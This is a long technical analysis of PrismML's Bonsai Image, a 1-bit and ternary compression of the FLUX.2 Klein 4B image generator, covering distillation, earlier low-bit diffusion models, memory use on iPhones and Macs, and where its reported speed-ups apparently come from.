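A second reason to distil a model like FLUX.2 Klein 4B is that ordinary retraining on real pictures would teach it the plain average velocity again, and it could lose the ability to finish in four steps. A student trained to imitate the four-step model keeps the same targets.

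The student can be trained to match the original network block by block or only at the final output. Matching single blocks gives quick, detailed feedback, but it also forces the student to reproduce intermediate numbers that may be unnecessary in a low-bit network. Matching only the final output lets the student reach it through different intermediate numbers, but learning is slow, and training can fail altogether when activations are rounded.

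Yang and colleagues first train each block of the student separately, always with inputs from the teacher, so that errors can't build up. They then train neighbouring blocks together in groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and finally all 28 blocks of their test network. After that, they use ordinary quantization-aware training or distillation on the full network.

One test of the staged method used DiT-XL/2, a small diffusion transformer that makes pictures of everyday objects and animals, with ternary weights and 4-bit activations. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, was 5.57 with direct quantization-aware training and 3.30 with the staged method (lower is better). The staged method's pictures were also more varied. Another test used FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion weights, with 4-bit weights and activations. On GenEval, which tests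 whether pictures contain the requested objects, direct training scored 0.530 and distillation scored 0.659.

The FLUX-family training took only 18 hours on four H200 data-centre GPUs for 4-bit weights. Binary weights would surely need longer, but this suggests that retraining a 4B model with a teacher is well within the means of a small company.

### Low-bit image models before Bonsai

Before PrismML, three projects from 2024 had made image generators with such small weights, using different methods.

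In TerDiT, Lu and colleagues applied BitNet's approach to diffusion transformers. They trained ternary networks with 600 million to 4.2 billion weights from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The largest takes up 1.1 GB, compared with about 16 GB at 32 bits per weight. Its FID was 2.42, worse than the 2.10 of a full-precision model of the same size. The networks could only generate pictures from fixed categories, not from written prompts.

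In BitsFusion, Sui and colleagues at Snap and Rutgers University compressed the image network of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 1.72 GB to 219 MB, an average of 1.99 bits per weight. They measured how much picture quality fell when they compressed each layer alone, and used the results to give each layer between 1 and 3 bits per weight. Then they retrained the network, first to match the original's output and then on real pictures. They reported that the compressed network made better pictures than the original. This doesn't show that low-bit weights improve pictures, because some of the gain may have come from the extra training, which the original didn't get.

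The closest precedent is *1.58-bit FLUX*, by a team at ByteDance. They made 99.5% of the weights in FLUX.1-dev's transformer ternary, using only the original model's outputs and no image data. The file became 7.7 times smaller, about what 2-bit storage should give, and the model needed 5.1 times less memory to run. In their tests, it followed prompts about as well as the original, but it rendered fine detail less well at high resolution. The paper gives few details of how they trained it.

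By the end of 2024, ternary weights had worked in a large FLUX model. The binary variant of Bonsai Image goes further than BitsFusion, which used single bits only in the layers that tolerated them. PrismML also had a harder starting point in one respect, because its base model makes a picture in four steps, while FLUX.1-dev usually takes around fifty.

### Sensitive layers and steps

These projects and later ones fairly consistently suggest that the modulation layers, which tell the blocks how much noise to expect, need more than one or two bits per weight unless the architecture is changed. Lu and colleagues found that ternary modulation layers produced very large numbers and hindered training, so they added a normalization step to limit those numbers. Lee and colleagues gave the modulation layers 4 bits even when the rest of the network had 2. However, biali's 8-bit conversion suggests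 that the layers don't need the 16 bits PrismML gave them.

Rounding the activations seems to hurt more than rounding the weights. *RobuQ* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the JustQuant researchers, identifies activations as the main bottleneck in low-bit diffusion transformers. Its models have ternary weights throughout, and only the precision of the activations varies from layer to layer, down to an average of 2 bits. If the paper is right, PrismML took on the easier part of the problem by rounding the weights rather than the activations.

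*BinaryAttention* (2026) shows that attention can still work when its queries and keys are reduced to one bit per number, which leaves only their signs for comparing image patches. Its diffusion transformer reached an FID of 2.19, on a par with full precision. The models were already trained, but they needed up to 4 million more rounds of training to work with the one-bit values.

There is less evidence about the denoising steps. Sui and colleagues measured the largest errors close to pure noise and concentrated training there. *Text Embedding Knows How to Quantize Text-Guided Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a system that sets the precision of each step and layer according to the image quality it predicts from the prompt. Its reported gains imply that steps and prompts differ in how much precision they need. Neither project used a four-step model, where the long last step may well be more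 sensitive than the steps near pure noise.

### What PrismML has disclosed

PrismML has published the weights, the storage format and the list of layers it didn't compress, but not the procedure that produced the weights. Its press release for Bonsai Image describes the company as "built on proprietary Caltech intellectual property". The model card cites a white paper, *Bonsai Image 4B: Low-Bit Diffusion on Apple Silicon and Consumer GPUs*. PrismML's summary of the paper lists benchmarks, kernels and memory analysis, but no compression method.

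PrismML's documentation page *Community & Resources* lists a "training approach" among the contents of the white papers for its 8B and 27B language models, and PrismML promises full technical details of the training in *Announcing 1-bit Bonsai*. But bopi-bot (2026), summarizing the 8B white paper in *1-bit Bonsai 8B*, found no training details, only a reference to "mathematically grounded advances". Although the summary puts several benchmark scores in the wrong rows, it is unlikely to have missed a whole training recipe.

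Outsiders have made incompatible guesses about the method. omkamal describes Bonsai Image as the product of extreme post-training quantization. bopi-bot uses the same term for the 8B model because PrismML started from a finished model, but a finished model can also be retrained. zk0hf, in *Bonsai-27B-mlx-1bit, vision tower at 4-bit*, credits quantization-aware training. None of them cites a statement by PrismML that would settle the question.

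The evidence favours some form of retraining. In the press release for the 8B model, PrismML said the model was trained on Google's v4 TPUs, a type of AI chip. Alibaba had already trained the underlying Qwen3 8B, so PrismML was presumably referring to its own further training.

The results of the 27B model point the same way. In *Bonsai-27B-mlx-1bit*, thoddnn reproduces PrismML's comparison with a conventional "2-bit" version of Qwen3.6 27B, which takes 2.8 bits per weight. That version averaged 72.7 over 15 benchmarks, compared with 85.1 for the original, 80.5 for Ternary Bonsai and 76.1 for 1-bit Bonsai. Both Bonsai models use far fewer bits than the conventional version, which did worst on long chains of reasoning. It scored 57.5 on a 2026 mathematics competition, where 1-bit Bonsai scored 87.1. These are PrismML's own measurements. Ordinary rounding can't explain the gap, though a better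 calibration method could explain part of it.

(The same card does describe how PrismML trained a small helper network that speeds up the 27B model. The recipe includes distillation, so the company certainly uses the technique. It doesn't follow that it used it for the compression.)

The method may also have improved since Bonsai Image. PrismML reports that its ternary 27B model from September keeps 98.2% of the original's benchmark performance, up from about 95% in July. PrismML lists a stronger base model among the changes and gives no details of the compression, so the cause of the gain is unclear.

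Hassibi's academic work hints at the thinking behind the company. In the paper mentioned above, Akhtiamov and colleagues study a simplified network in which the hidden layers have random weights and only the last layer is trained. They prove that, in the limit of very wide layers and large amounts of data, replacing every hidden weight with its sign times a common scale does not increase the network's error on new data.

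This is consistent with the 36% rounding error because the hidden weights in this model are random to begin with. Random signs work as well as random numbers there, and the last layer learns to use whatever they produce. The weights of FLUX.2 Klein 4B are the result of long training, and rounding destroys some of what the network learned. So the theorem doesn't explain Bonsai Image, and the paper doesn't present it as PrismML's method. The principle that carries over is that a network can tolerate very crude weights if the rest of it adapts to them.

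FLUX.2 Klein 4B and the unpacked version of the 1-bit model are both public, so comparing their weights could narrow down what PrismML did. If PrismML had only rounded the weights, every sign would match that of the original weight, and every scale would be the mean absolute value of the original weights in its group. Flipped signs would point to calibration or retraining. Flips that reduce the whole network's error while making individual layers less accurate would be strong evidence of retraining.

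## What fills the device's memory

A device that makes pictures with Bonsai Image has to store the text encoder and the VAE as well as the diffusion transformer. In the Apple build of the ternary variant, the transformer accounts for little more than a third of the payload:

| Part | FLUX.2 Klein 4B | Ternary Bonsai Image | 1-bit Bonsai Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion transformer | 7.75 GB | 1.43 GB | 0.97 GB |
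| Text encoder | 8.05 GB | 2.28 GB | 2.28 GB |
| VAE | 0.17 GB | 0.17 GB | 0.17 GB |
| Total | 15.97 GB | 3.88 GB | 3.42 GB |

PrismML lists the sizes of all three parts only for the ternary variant. The rest of the table is based on the assumptions that the 1-bit variant has the same text encoder and VAE, and that the VAE, which PrismML left at 16 bits, is the same size in the original. Subtraction then gives 8.05 GB for the original text encoder, which is enough for 4.02 billion 16-bit weights, as expected for Qwen3-4B.

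The text encoder is now the largest part, at 59% of the ternary payload and two thirds of the 1-bit payload. This is why the 1-bit variant's download is only 4.7 times smaller than the original, even though its transformer is 8.3 times smaller. The ternary variant's download is 4.1 times smaller and its transformer 6.4 times smaller. Even if the transformer took up no space, the other two parts would add up to 2.45 GB.

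Nearly half of the total saving has nothing to do with binary or ternary weights. PrismML cut the text encoder to 4 bits per weight, which is a fairly ordinary degree of compression, and this saved 5.77 GB. Making the transformer ternary saved 6.32 GB. (The encoder actually takes about 4.5 bits per weight, probably because MLX's 4-bit format normally has a scale and a bias for every 64 weights.)

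With the encoder included, the 1-bit download is only 12% smaller than the ternary one, so the choice between the two variants matters less for storage.

The Nvidia build is a little larger. omkamal, who tested the ternary variant on an RTX 4090 graphics card, reports about 1.5 GB for the transformer and 2.8 GB for the text encoder.

### Loading and dropping the text encoder

The device doesn't need all three networks at the same time. On Apple hardware, PrismML's software works through them in stages:

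1. It loads the text encoder, runs the prompt through it once and keeps the resulting numbers.
2. It drops the text encoder from memory.
3. It runs the diffusion transformer four times.
4. It decodes the finished grid with the VAE, one tile at a time.

Dropping the encoder frees nearly all the memory it used, because only its small output has to stay. The transformer uses three lists of 2,560 numbers for each piece of text, or about 15 KB at 16 bits per number. Even for a prompt of 512 pieces, the output takes less than 8 MB, compared with 2.28 GB for the encoder.

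PrismML calls this step "offloading". On a desktop PC, this often means moving a network from the graphics card's memory to the computer's main memory. On an iPhone, the processor and the graphics chip share the same memory, according to Apple's *Metal Best Practices Guide*, so the software has to free the encoder's memory and then load the encoder from storage again for a new prompt. Changing only the seed doesn't require reloading it if the app has kept the numbers for the old prompt.

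On a graphics card with plenty of memory, it makes more sense to keep everything loaded. omkamal's setup did this, using 4.7 to 5.2 GB of the card's 24 GB, and could then make a batch of pictures from different prompts without reloading anything.

### Decoding in tiles

The VAE is by far the smallest network, but it can need a lot of working memory because its last layers process all 1,048,576 pixels of a 1024×1024 picture, while the transformer works on patches. A layer that computes 128 numbers per pixel, which is typical of such networks, produces 268 MB of output at 16 bits. The decoder may need to hold several such outputs at once.

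PrismML's software therefore decodes the picture in tiles of 128×128 pixels. The same layer's output then takes up only 4 MB, because a tile has 1/64 as many pixels as the picture. The software can reuse that memory for the next tile.

Neighbouring tiles may not quite match in colour or texture, because the decoder processes each tile without using data from outside it. Programs usually avoid visible seams by overlapping the tiles and blending the edges, which means decoding some pixels more than once.

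According to PrismML's model card, the VAE can become a more visible memory bottleneck once the transformer is small. A few hundred extra megabytes hardly matter next to the original model's 7.75 GB transformer, but they could be a large fraction of the 1-bit variant's total memory use.

### Mean and peak memory

PrismML reports the mean active memory, which is the average amount in use while the device makes a picture:

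| Picture size | 1-bit | Ternary | FLUX.2 Klein 4B | Reduction (1-bit / ternary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512×512 | 1.50 GB | 1.96 GB | 11.74 GB | 7.8× / 6.0× |
| 1024×1024 | 1.95 GB | 2.38 GB | 14.39 GB | 7.4× / 6.0× |

These numbers fit the stages above. The transformer and VAE together take up 1.60 GB in the ternary variant and 1.14 GB in the 1-bit variant. Subtracting these sizes from the mean memory use leaves 0.36 GB at 512×512 and about 0.8 GB at 1024×1024 for both variants. So the average is mostly the transformer, the VAE and some working memory, and the text encoder is in memory too briefly to add much.

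The working memory grows with the picture's size because the transformer stores intermediate results for every patch. The widest layer in its blocks computes 27,648 numbers per patch. These take up 57 MB for the 1,024 patches of a 512×512 picture and 226 MB for the 4,096 patches of a 1024×1024 one.

The original model's figures are harder to explain. Its transformer and VAE take up 7.92 GB, so its mean memory use includes another 3.8 GB at the smaller picture size and 6.5 GB at the larger one. The memory needed for intermediate results depends on the architecture and the picture size, so smaller weights shouldn't change it much. PrismML compared its own software with the standard version of MFLUX, a program that runs FLUX models on Macs. MFLUX may have kept the text encoder in memory for longer, or decoded the picture in one piece.

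Some of the sixfold reduction therefore probably comes from more memory-efficient software. If the original model also needed only 0.36 GB on top of its transformer and VAE, it would take about 8.3 GB at 512×512. The reduction would then be 4.2-fold for the ternary variant and 5.5-fold for the 1-bit variant. This estimate is rough, but it is a fairer measure of the smaller transformer's contribution.

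Peak memory use matters more than the mean in determining whether the model will run on a device. For example, if a six-second run uses 1.9 GB except for half a second at 3.9 GB, the mean is less than 2.1 GB, but a device with only 3 GB available can't complete the run.

Mean and peak memory use are easy to confuse. When a Hacker News user asked for the minimum requirements, another replied with PrismML's mean memory figures and put storage at about half that, roughly the size of the transformer alone. The first user found this "very low". A third, tcarambat1010, then reported that the ternary variant takes 3.8 GB on disk and peaks at about 3.7 GB of memory at 512×512, nearly twice the mean.

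PrismML's launch post, model card and documentation give no peak memory figures, so we have to infer which stage causes the 3.7 GB peak. Denoising can't be the cause because it needs only around 2 GB. Decoding is also unlikely, since decoding in tiles keeps its working memory small. The text encoder alone would take 2.28 GB plus a little working memory. But 3.7 GB is close to the size of the whole payload, so all three networks were most likely in memory together while the text encoder processed the prompt.

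*PrismML Bonsai Image* (2026), an AI-written summary of a video test by Tim Carambat, also gives a peak of 3.7 GB for the ternary variant, and 13 GB for the full-precision model on an H100 data-centre GPU. That is a 3.5-fold reduction, but the comparison is loose because the two models ran on different hardware and software, and the summary is second-hand. The summary describes the 1-bit variant's memory savings over the ternary one as marginal, which makes sense if the peak includes a text encoder that both variants share.

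### How much memory an iPhone app can use

An app shares an iPhone's memory with the operating system and other apps. According to Apple's *Reducing your app's memory use*, iOS sets a memory limit for each app that depends on the device, and terminates any app that exceeds it. Developers can ask for a higher limit if their app's core features would benefit, but Apple grants it only on some models.

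Apple's pages on these limits don't give numbers, so the best evidence comes from developers. In *iPhone app memory limit seems capped to 6GB*, a post on Apple's developer forum, one of them measured a limit of about 6 GB on an iPhone 16 Pro Max with 8 GB of memory. An iPhone 17 Pro Max with 12 GB had the same limit, even with Apple's permission for extra memory. The developer's 4.4 GB language model could process pictures, sound and video without crashing only after the developer shrank a graphics cache from 512 MB to 64 MB.

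PrismML notes that the full-precision FLUX.2 Klein 4B doesn't fit within the 12 GB of an iPhone 17 Pro Max. With a payload of 15.97 GB, it obviously can't be in memory all at once. Loading the networks in turn wouldn't help either if the limit is 6 GB, because the text encoder (8.05 GB) and the transformer (7.75 GB) are each too large on their own. Another forum post, *Metal recommendedMaxWorkingSetSize vs actual RAM on iPhone (LLM load fails)*, describes a similar failure on an iPhone Air, which also has 12 GB. A language model with 7.32 GB of weights wouldn't load, while smaller ones ran. (Milder compression than PrismML's is enough to get FLUX.2 Klein 4B under the limit.)

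PrismML advises at least 8 GB of memory "for the best experience" but doesn't say why. The reason may be the limit on how much memory an app can use. If an 8 GB iPhone allows an app about 6 GB, a peak of 3.7 GB leaves more than 2 GB to spare, which is useful for larger pictures. The iPhone 15 Pro, the oldest model PrismML recommends, was among the first iPhones with 8 GB.

A 4 GB iPhone is too small for the current version. In *jetsam per-process-limit*, a game developer reports crashes on such phones at a limit of 2,098 MB, and the text encoder alone needs more than that.

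### Ports to an older iPhone and an Android phone

Phones with 6 GB fall in between, and at least one can run Bonsai Image. Developers at Duration ported the 1-bit variant to an iPhone 12 Pro from 2020. The app's bundle is 3.7 GB and its memory use peaks at about 3 GB, according to Duration's *Generating images with a 2025 Android* (2026). The peak is smaller than the bundle, so the app can't be holding everything in memory at once. It is about what one would expect if the text encoder were loaded more or less by itself.

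The port suggests that PrismML's 8 GB recommendation is for comfortable use. The port still leaves much less room for error than a newer phone would, and Duration calls the 3 GB "careful".

Duration's second port, for the Samsung Galaxy S25+ (a 2025 Android phone with 12 GB of memory), used far more space. The developers ran the transformer on the phone's NPU, a chip designed for neural networks. To do this, they had to expand the 1-bit weights, which increased the bundle to about 10.7 GB. The original 16-bit transformer plus the compressed text encoder and VAE would take up 10.2 GB, so the port lost practically all the storage that PrismML had saved on the transformer.

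Its peak memory was still only about 5 GB. This is less than a 16-bit transformer needs, so the software presumably loads the transformer in pieces. The phone's ordinary processor could use the packed 1-bit weights without expanding them, but it took 8 to 9 minutes per picture.

### What a smaller text encoder would save

Several Hacker News users noticed that the text encoder was now the obvious part to shrink next. One of them, jeroenhd, thought the memory savings were less useful if the device had to load such a large encoder first. Another, potatoman22, wondered why PrismML hadn't used one of its own Bonsai language models as the encoder.

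In the Apple format, PrismML's 1-bit language model with 4 billion weights would take about 0.63 GB, compared with 2.28 GB for the current encoder. Using it as the encoder would reduce the 1-bit payload from 3.42 GB to about 1.8 GB, one-ninth the size of the original. A ternary encoder would reduce the ternary payload from 3.88 GB to about 2.7 GB.

Mean active memory would hardly change, because the encoder isn't in memory for most of the run. But the download would be smaller, peak memory use would be lower, and each new prompt would require loading less data.

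PrismML hasn't explained why it kept the 4-bit encoder, but there is a technical obstacle to using a 1-bit one. The diffusion transformer takes its input directly from three of the encoder's inner layers, and it was trained on the values Qwen3-4B computes there. A 1-bit model could write nearly as well as Qwen3-4B but compute quite different values in those layers, which would cause the transformer to misinterpret the prompt.

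PrismML could get around this by training a low-bit encoder to reproduce the numbers in those three layers. Switching to a smaller language model would be harder. A model with 1.7 billion weights would take only about 1 GB even at 4 bits, but its lists of numbers have a different length, so the transformer would need an adapter and further training.

A more modest saving requires no training. Black Forest Labs' software for FLUX.2 Klein takes the numbers from layers 9, 18 and 27 of the text encoder, which has 36 layers. The last nine have no effect on the picture. Deleting them would save about 0.5 GB at 4 bits per weight, and the pictures would stay exactly the same. PrismML doesn't seem to have done this in the Apple build, since 2.28 GB is the right size for the complete model. (jeroenhd put the encoder in the browser demo at 1.8 GB, so somebody may have trimmed that version already.)

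With a 1-bit encoder, even a 4 GB iPhone might be able to run the 1-bit variant. Denoising would then use the most memory of any stage, around 1.5 GB for a 512×512 picture, leaving the app about 0.6 GB below the limit at which iOS would terminate it.

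## What makes generation faster, and what does not

On a Mac with an M4 Pro chip, the ternary variant of Bonsai Image makes a 512×512 picture in 5.78 seconds, according to PrismML's model card. The company also timed the full-precision FLUX.2 Klein 4B in the standard version of MFLUX, the Mac program for FLUX models. Bonsai Image was 3.15 times as fast at 512×512 and 5.56 times as fast at 1024×1024.

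| Picture size | Image patches | M4 Pro | Speed-up over stock MFLUX | iPhone 17 Pro Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128×128 | 64 | – | – | 2.7 s |
| 256×256 | 256 | – | – | 4.0 s |
| 512×512 | 1,024 | 5.78 s | 3.15× | 9.4 s |
| 1024×1024 | 4,096 | 24.26 s | 5.56× | 34.0 s |

PrismML also gives times per denoising step, such as 1.44 seconds on the Mac at 512×512. Four steps add up to the time given for the whole picture, which leaves no time for the text encoder and the VAE. Either the timings exclude those two networks, or PrismML divided the total by four.

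Reduced memory traffic explains very little of Bonsai Image's speed-up, although it is how compression speeds up language models. In its launch post, PrismML writes that because each step runs the transformer again, "transformer size directly shapes memory pressure, bandwidth demand, and local inference speed". A Hacker News user, goofy_lemur, similarly guessed that memory bandwidth limits these models and that one-bit weights can be read from memory much faster.

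### Reading and arithmetic in one denoising step

In each step, the chip has to fetch the transformer's weights from memory and calculate with them. The M4 Pro can read 273 GB per second, according to Apple (2024). Reading the weights once therefore takes

1.43 GB / 273 GB/s ≈ 0.005 s

for the ternary Apple build, and

7.75 GB / 273 GB/s ≈ 0.028 s

for the original. The smaller file saves 23 milliseconds per step, or about a tenth of a second per picture. From PrismML's ratio, the stock program needed about 18.2 seconds, so the gap to explain is more than 12 seconds.

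The arithmetic takes far longer. A 512×512 picture has 1,024 patches, and the text adds up to 512 more entries, the length to which *FLUX.2 Klein 4B, ONNX for the browser* pads every prompt. The large matrices hold 3.68 billion weights, but each entry meets only about 3.07 billion of them, because text and image have separate weights in the double-stream blocks. Every weight an entry meets costs one multiplication and one addition:

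1,536 · 3.07 billion · 2 ≈ 9.4 trillion operations

Comparing queries with keys and mixing the values adds about 0.7 trillion, for a total of roughly 10 trillion per step.

To turn this into seconds, we need the chip's real speed. *Apple vs. Oranges* (2025) measured 2.9 trillion operations per second on the GPU of the basic M4, which is 63% of its theoretical maximum. The M4 Pro has up to twice the M4's graphics performance, according to Cult of Mac, so it should manage about 5.8 trillion. At that rate a step takes 1.7 seconds with 512 text entries and 1.1 seconds with hardly any. PrismML's 1.44 seconds falls in between. For 1024×1024, the same calculation with 512 text entries gives 6.0 seconds per step, and PrismML measured 6.06. (Such a close match is partly luck, since the measured speed of the M4 was for 32-bit numbers and the doubling is approximate.)

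Reading the weights once takes less than half a percent of a step's time. The GPU may read them more than once, because its fast on-chip memory holds only a small piece of a matrix at a time. But even twenty readings would take only 0.1 seconds per step for Bonsai Image and 0.6 seconds for the original, which is too little to explain the actual difference of 3.1 seconds between them.

The iPhone timings provide a check on how much time goes to reading the weights, without relying on chip figures. A 128×128 picture needs the same weights as a 1024×1024 one, and each of its steps takes 0.68 seconds. Reading the weights once can't take longer than that, so it accounts for at most 8% of an 8.5-second step at full size. The small picture still takes 2.7 seconds, which is surprisingly long for 1/64 of the pixels, probably because the transformer has to process the text however small the picture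 is. Counting the 512 text entries, the transformer processes only eight times as many entries for the large picture as for the small one.

### Why language models gain more

A language model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it has to read all its weights for each one. For a 16-bit model with 8 billion weights, that means reading 16 GB per token, which takes the M4 Pro 59 milliseconds. The arithmetic for a single token takes about 3 milliseconds. Nearly all the time is spent reading weights, so smaller weights make the model much faster.

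PrismML's compressed language models run faster than the 16-bit originals, but the speed-up is smaller than the size reduction. PrismML lists its 1-bit 8B model as 12.8 times smaller than the original and 8.4 times faster on an M4 Pro. For the ternary 4B model, the figures are 7.1 times smaller and 4.8 times faster, according to thoddnn's copy of PrismML's model card, *Ternary-Bonsai-4B-mlx-2bit*. One would expect this gap, because once the weights can be read very quickly, arithmetic and other overheads start to matter.

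Whether reading the weights or doing the arithmetic takes longer depends on how many entries share each reading. On an M4 Pro with 16-bit weights, the two take equally long at about 21 entries. A language model writing for a single user processes one entry at a time, so reading takes longer, while Bonsai Image processes more than a thousand, so arithmetic takes longer.

The same effect appears when a server generates several texts at once. PyTorch's *Accelerating LLM Inference with GemLite, TorchAO and SGLang* (2025) reports tests of an 8B language model on Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs. Cutting the model's weights to 4 bits made it 1.95 times as fast with one text at a time, but only 1.16 times as fast with 32 at once.

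Comparing Apple's M4 and M5 chips helps separate the effects of memory bandwidth and computing speed. The M5 has 28% more memory bandwidth than the M4, and its GPU adds "Neural Accelerators", dedicated units for multiplying matrices. In Apple's tests, language models generated text 19 to 27% faster on the M5, about in line with the added bandwidth, while a 4-bit version of the image generator FLUX.1-dev became more than 3.8 times as fast. More bandwidth can't account for that, so most of the speedup must come from the matrix units. Draw Things' *Metal FlashAttention v2.5 w/ Neural Accelerators* reports a similar gain, up to 4.6 times, for an app with its own image-generation software.

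These units probably also explain why the iPhone does so well in PrismML's table. At 1024×1024, it takes only 1.4 times as long as the M4 Pro, a much bigger chip. By the count above, the phone performs about 4 trillion operations per second, more than *Apple vs. Oranges* measured on a basic M4. According to *Rigel* (2026), a study of the M4 Max's GPU, Apple introduced the accelerators with the A19 and M5 generation, so the iPhone 17 Pro Max has them in its A19 Pro, while the older M4 Pro does not.

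### What a low-bit kernel does

In principle, ternary weights could also save time by simplifying the arithmetic. A hardware unit could add the inputs whose weight is +1, subtract those whose weight is −1, skip the rest, and multiply the result once by the group scale. This would replace 128 multiplications with one. c0rruptbytes, another Hacker News user, hoped for this kind of gain, but jjcm replied that Bonsai still multiplies in 16 bits.

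jjcm is right about the current software. For each piece of a matrix, a typical low-bit kernel does the following:

1. It fetches the packed weights from memory, with four ternary weights to a byte.
2. It separates the codes by shifting the bits and masking out the ones it doesn't need.
3. It converts each code to a 16-bit weight by subtracting an offset and multiplying by the group scale.
4. It multiplies these weights by the 16-bit activations of many entries and adds up the products.

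For example, the byte 10 00 01 10 holds the codes 2, 0, 1 and 2. With an offset of 1 and a scale of 0.02, these become the weights 0.02, −0.02, 0 and 0.02. The rest is ordinary 16-bit matrix multiplication, which performs every multiplication, including those by zero. The kernel discards the unpacked weights as it goes, so the full-size matrix never has to be held in memory.

This saves space but doesn't reduce the number of multiplications, and unpacking the weights adds work. *SVDQuant* (2024), which presents a 4-bit method for image generators, says that compressing only the weights can't speed up diffusion models because they spend their time on arithmetic, even when making a single picture. The chip has to convert the weights back to the precision of the activations before it can multiply. *ConvRot* (2025) makes the same argument. Tom's Hardware, which tests graphics hardware, also describes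 image generation as generally limited by the GPU's computing speed.

The arithmetic gets faster only if the developer also rounds the activations and the chip has circuits for calculating with lower-precision numbers. *SVDQuant* rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, and on Nvidia cards the 12B FLUX.1 model ran about three times as fast as a version with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Rounding the activations further reduces image quality.

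Ordinary devices have no such circuits for ternary weights. PrismML says in its model card that current software doesn't offer "fully native ternary execution as a standard hardware path". Even skipping the multiplications wouldn't help much on a normal GPU, because its arithmetic units multiply and add in one operation, which takes as long as adding alone.

The 1-bit variant, which needs PrismML's own versions of MLX and Gemlite, runs about 5 times as fast as the stock pipeline on Apple chips, according to PrismML's *Bonsai Image · Binary 4B*. This rounded figure does not suggest that the 1-bit variant is faster than the ternary one. It should be faster if reading the weights takes most of the time, because its transformer is a third smaller.

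*GemLite*, from Mobius Labs, supports weights of 1, 2, 4 or 8 bits and has several kernels for different amounts of work. Some are for language models that process one entry at a time. Others are for larger batches and use the card's tensor cores, Nvidia's counterpart to Apple's matrix units. Image generation needs the larger-batch kernels because a picture has a thousand patches.

Unpacking can take noticeable time on fast cards. PyTorch reports that when Gemlite's developers packed weights into 8-bit units instead of 32-bit ones, performance improved by up to 18% on Nvidia's A100 and 6% on the H100. One Hacker News user, mft_, reported that the Bonsai models are "marginally slower" than the FLUX.2 model they came from. The user didn't specify the hardware, but a small slowdown would be expected on a card that has plenty of memory and already runs the original efficiently.

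### Where the speed-up on the Mac comes from

If Bonsai Image performs the same arithmetic as the original, the two should take about the same time on the same Mac. PrismML measured a large difference, so the stock program was probably slow for a reason other than the arithmetic.

The times at the two picture sizes support this. They imply that stock MFLUX took 18.2 seconds at 512×512 and 135 seconds at 1024×1024, which is 7.4 times as long for four times the pixels. Bonsai Image took only 4.2 times as long. By the count above, the arithmetic should grow by a factor of 3.4 with 512 text entries and 4.5 with hardly any text, so Bonsai Image's increase is within the expected range, while stock MFLUX's is well above it. At the larger size, stock MFLUX would be performing only about 1 trillion operations per second, less than a fifth of what the chip can do.

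Larger weights can't cause this, because their size doesn't change with the size of the picture. Something in the stock program must become less efficient as pictures grow. One candidate is attention, which compares every entry with every other, so three times as many entries need nine times as many comparisons. Attention is only 7% of the arithmetic at 512×512 and 19% at 1024×1024, but a poor kernel could make it take much longer. Another candidate is the VAE, if the timings include it and the stock program decodes the whole picture at once.

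PrismML changed more than the weights. The setup guide kept by CatchNip shows that the Mac version installs a modified copy of MFLUX "with prism patches". Part of Bonsai Image's memory savings also seems to come from better software. PrismML hasn't explained what the patches do, so their share of the speed-up can only be inferred.

There is some outside evidence that FLUX.2 Klein can run faster on a Mac than stock MFLUX did in PrismML's test. scf4, in *FLUX.2 MLX*, published a separate program built on the same Apple framework. It makes a 512×512 picture in about 5 to 6 seconds on an M3 Max, as fast as Bonsai Image on an M4 Pro. The M3 Max has a larger GPU, but not three times as fast, so the software must matter too. (A commenter in the Hacker News thread also says that the Draw Things app generally runs the base model faster on an iPhone than PrismML's software runs Bonsai.)

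Even much faster matrix multiplication would be unlikely to produce PrismML's speedups alone. Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, profiled the larger FLUX.2 [dev] and found that it spent 67% of its time on matrix multiplication. If that part took no time, the model would be only three times as fast. The share in FLUX.2 Klein 4B may differ, but it would have to be at least 82% to allow a 5.56-fold speedup.

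A fair and easy test would be to run the original weights, or the unpacked version of Bonsai Image, through PrismML's patched program on the same Mac. If the estimate here is right, the full-size model would take around 6 seconds at 512×512. PrismML's published timings don't include this comparison.

Small weights do speed up generation when the original model doesn't fit in memory. The program then has to keep moving the original's weights in and out during generation, which is much slower than reading them from memory. *SVDQuant* tested this with FLUX.1-dev on a laptop with a 16 GB graphics card, where the 16-bit original had to keep part of its weights in the computer's main memory. The 4-bit model was 8.7 times as fast as the original and 3 times as fast as a version with only the weights compressed. Compressing only the weights therefore made generation about 2.9 times as fast (8.7 ÷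 3), even though that version still did its arithmetic in 16 bits.

PrismML's test Mac had 48 GB of memory, far more than either model needs, so a memory shortage can't explain its results. A shortage could matter on a Mac with 8 or 16 GB. The full-precision model doesn't run on an iPhone, so its speed there can't be compared with Bonsai Image's.

### First and later pictures on an Nvidia card

On omkamal's RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card, a picture between 512 and 768 pixels on a side took 0.5 to 1 second to generate after loading. Loading took about 16 seconds, and the first picture at each new size took another 2 to 11 seconds.

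The delay at each new picture size comes from preparing the kernels. The software compiles them when it first needs them, and Gemlite then tests several ways of dividing up the work and keeps the fastest. The best choice depends on the graphics card and the matrix dimensions, so a new picture size means new tests. Gemlite can save the results to a file and skip the tests next time.

For someone who wants a single picture, these delays matter more than the drawing time. omkamal made eight pictures in various shapes in 46 seconds, including loading, or nearly 4 seconds each after loading. Ten pictures in shapes the software had already prepared took 26 seconds, or about 1 second each after loading. PrismML's setup guide recommends keeping the studio running in the background and sending it requests, because the one-off script has to load the model every time.

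### The browser version

Bonsai Image also runs in a web browser through WebGPU, an interface that lets web pages use the computer's graphics chip. The user doesn't have to install anything, and the model still runs on the user's machine. AI-Radar's *PrismML Revolutionizes Local Inference* gives the size as about 3 GB.

In a browser, the smaller size matters mostly because the page has to download the model before it can generate an image. *FLUX.2 Klein 4B WebGPU*, a 16-bit conversion of the base model, is a 14.7 GB download, and the 8-bit conversion mentioned above is 6.5 GB. At 100 megabits per second, the download would take about 20 minutes for the 16-bit version, 9 minutes for the 8-bit version and 4 minutes for Bonsai Image.

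Browsers also impose limits that native programs don't have. According to the 8-bit conversion's documentation, a browser can't reserve a single block of 2 GiB, so larger files have to be loaded in pieces. The browser also didn't release graphics memory properly after running a network, so the conversion has to run the text encoder, the transformer and the VAE in separate background processes and shut each one down before starting the next.

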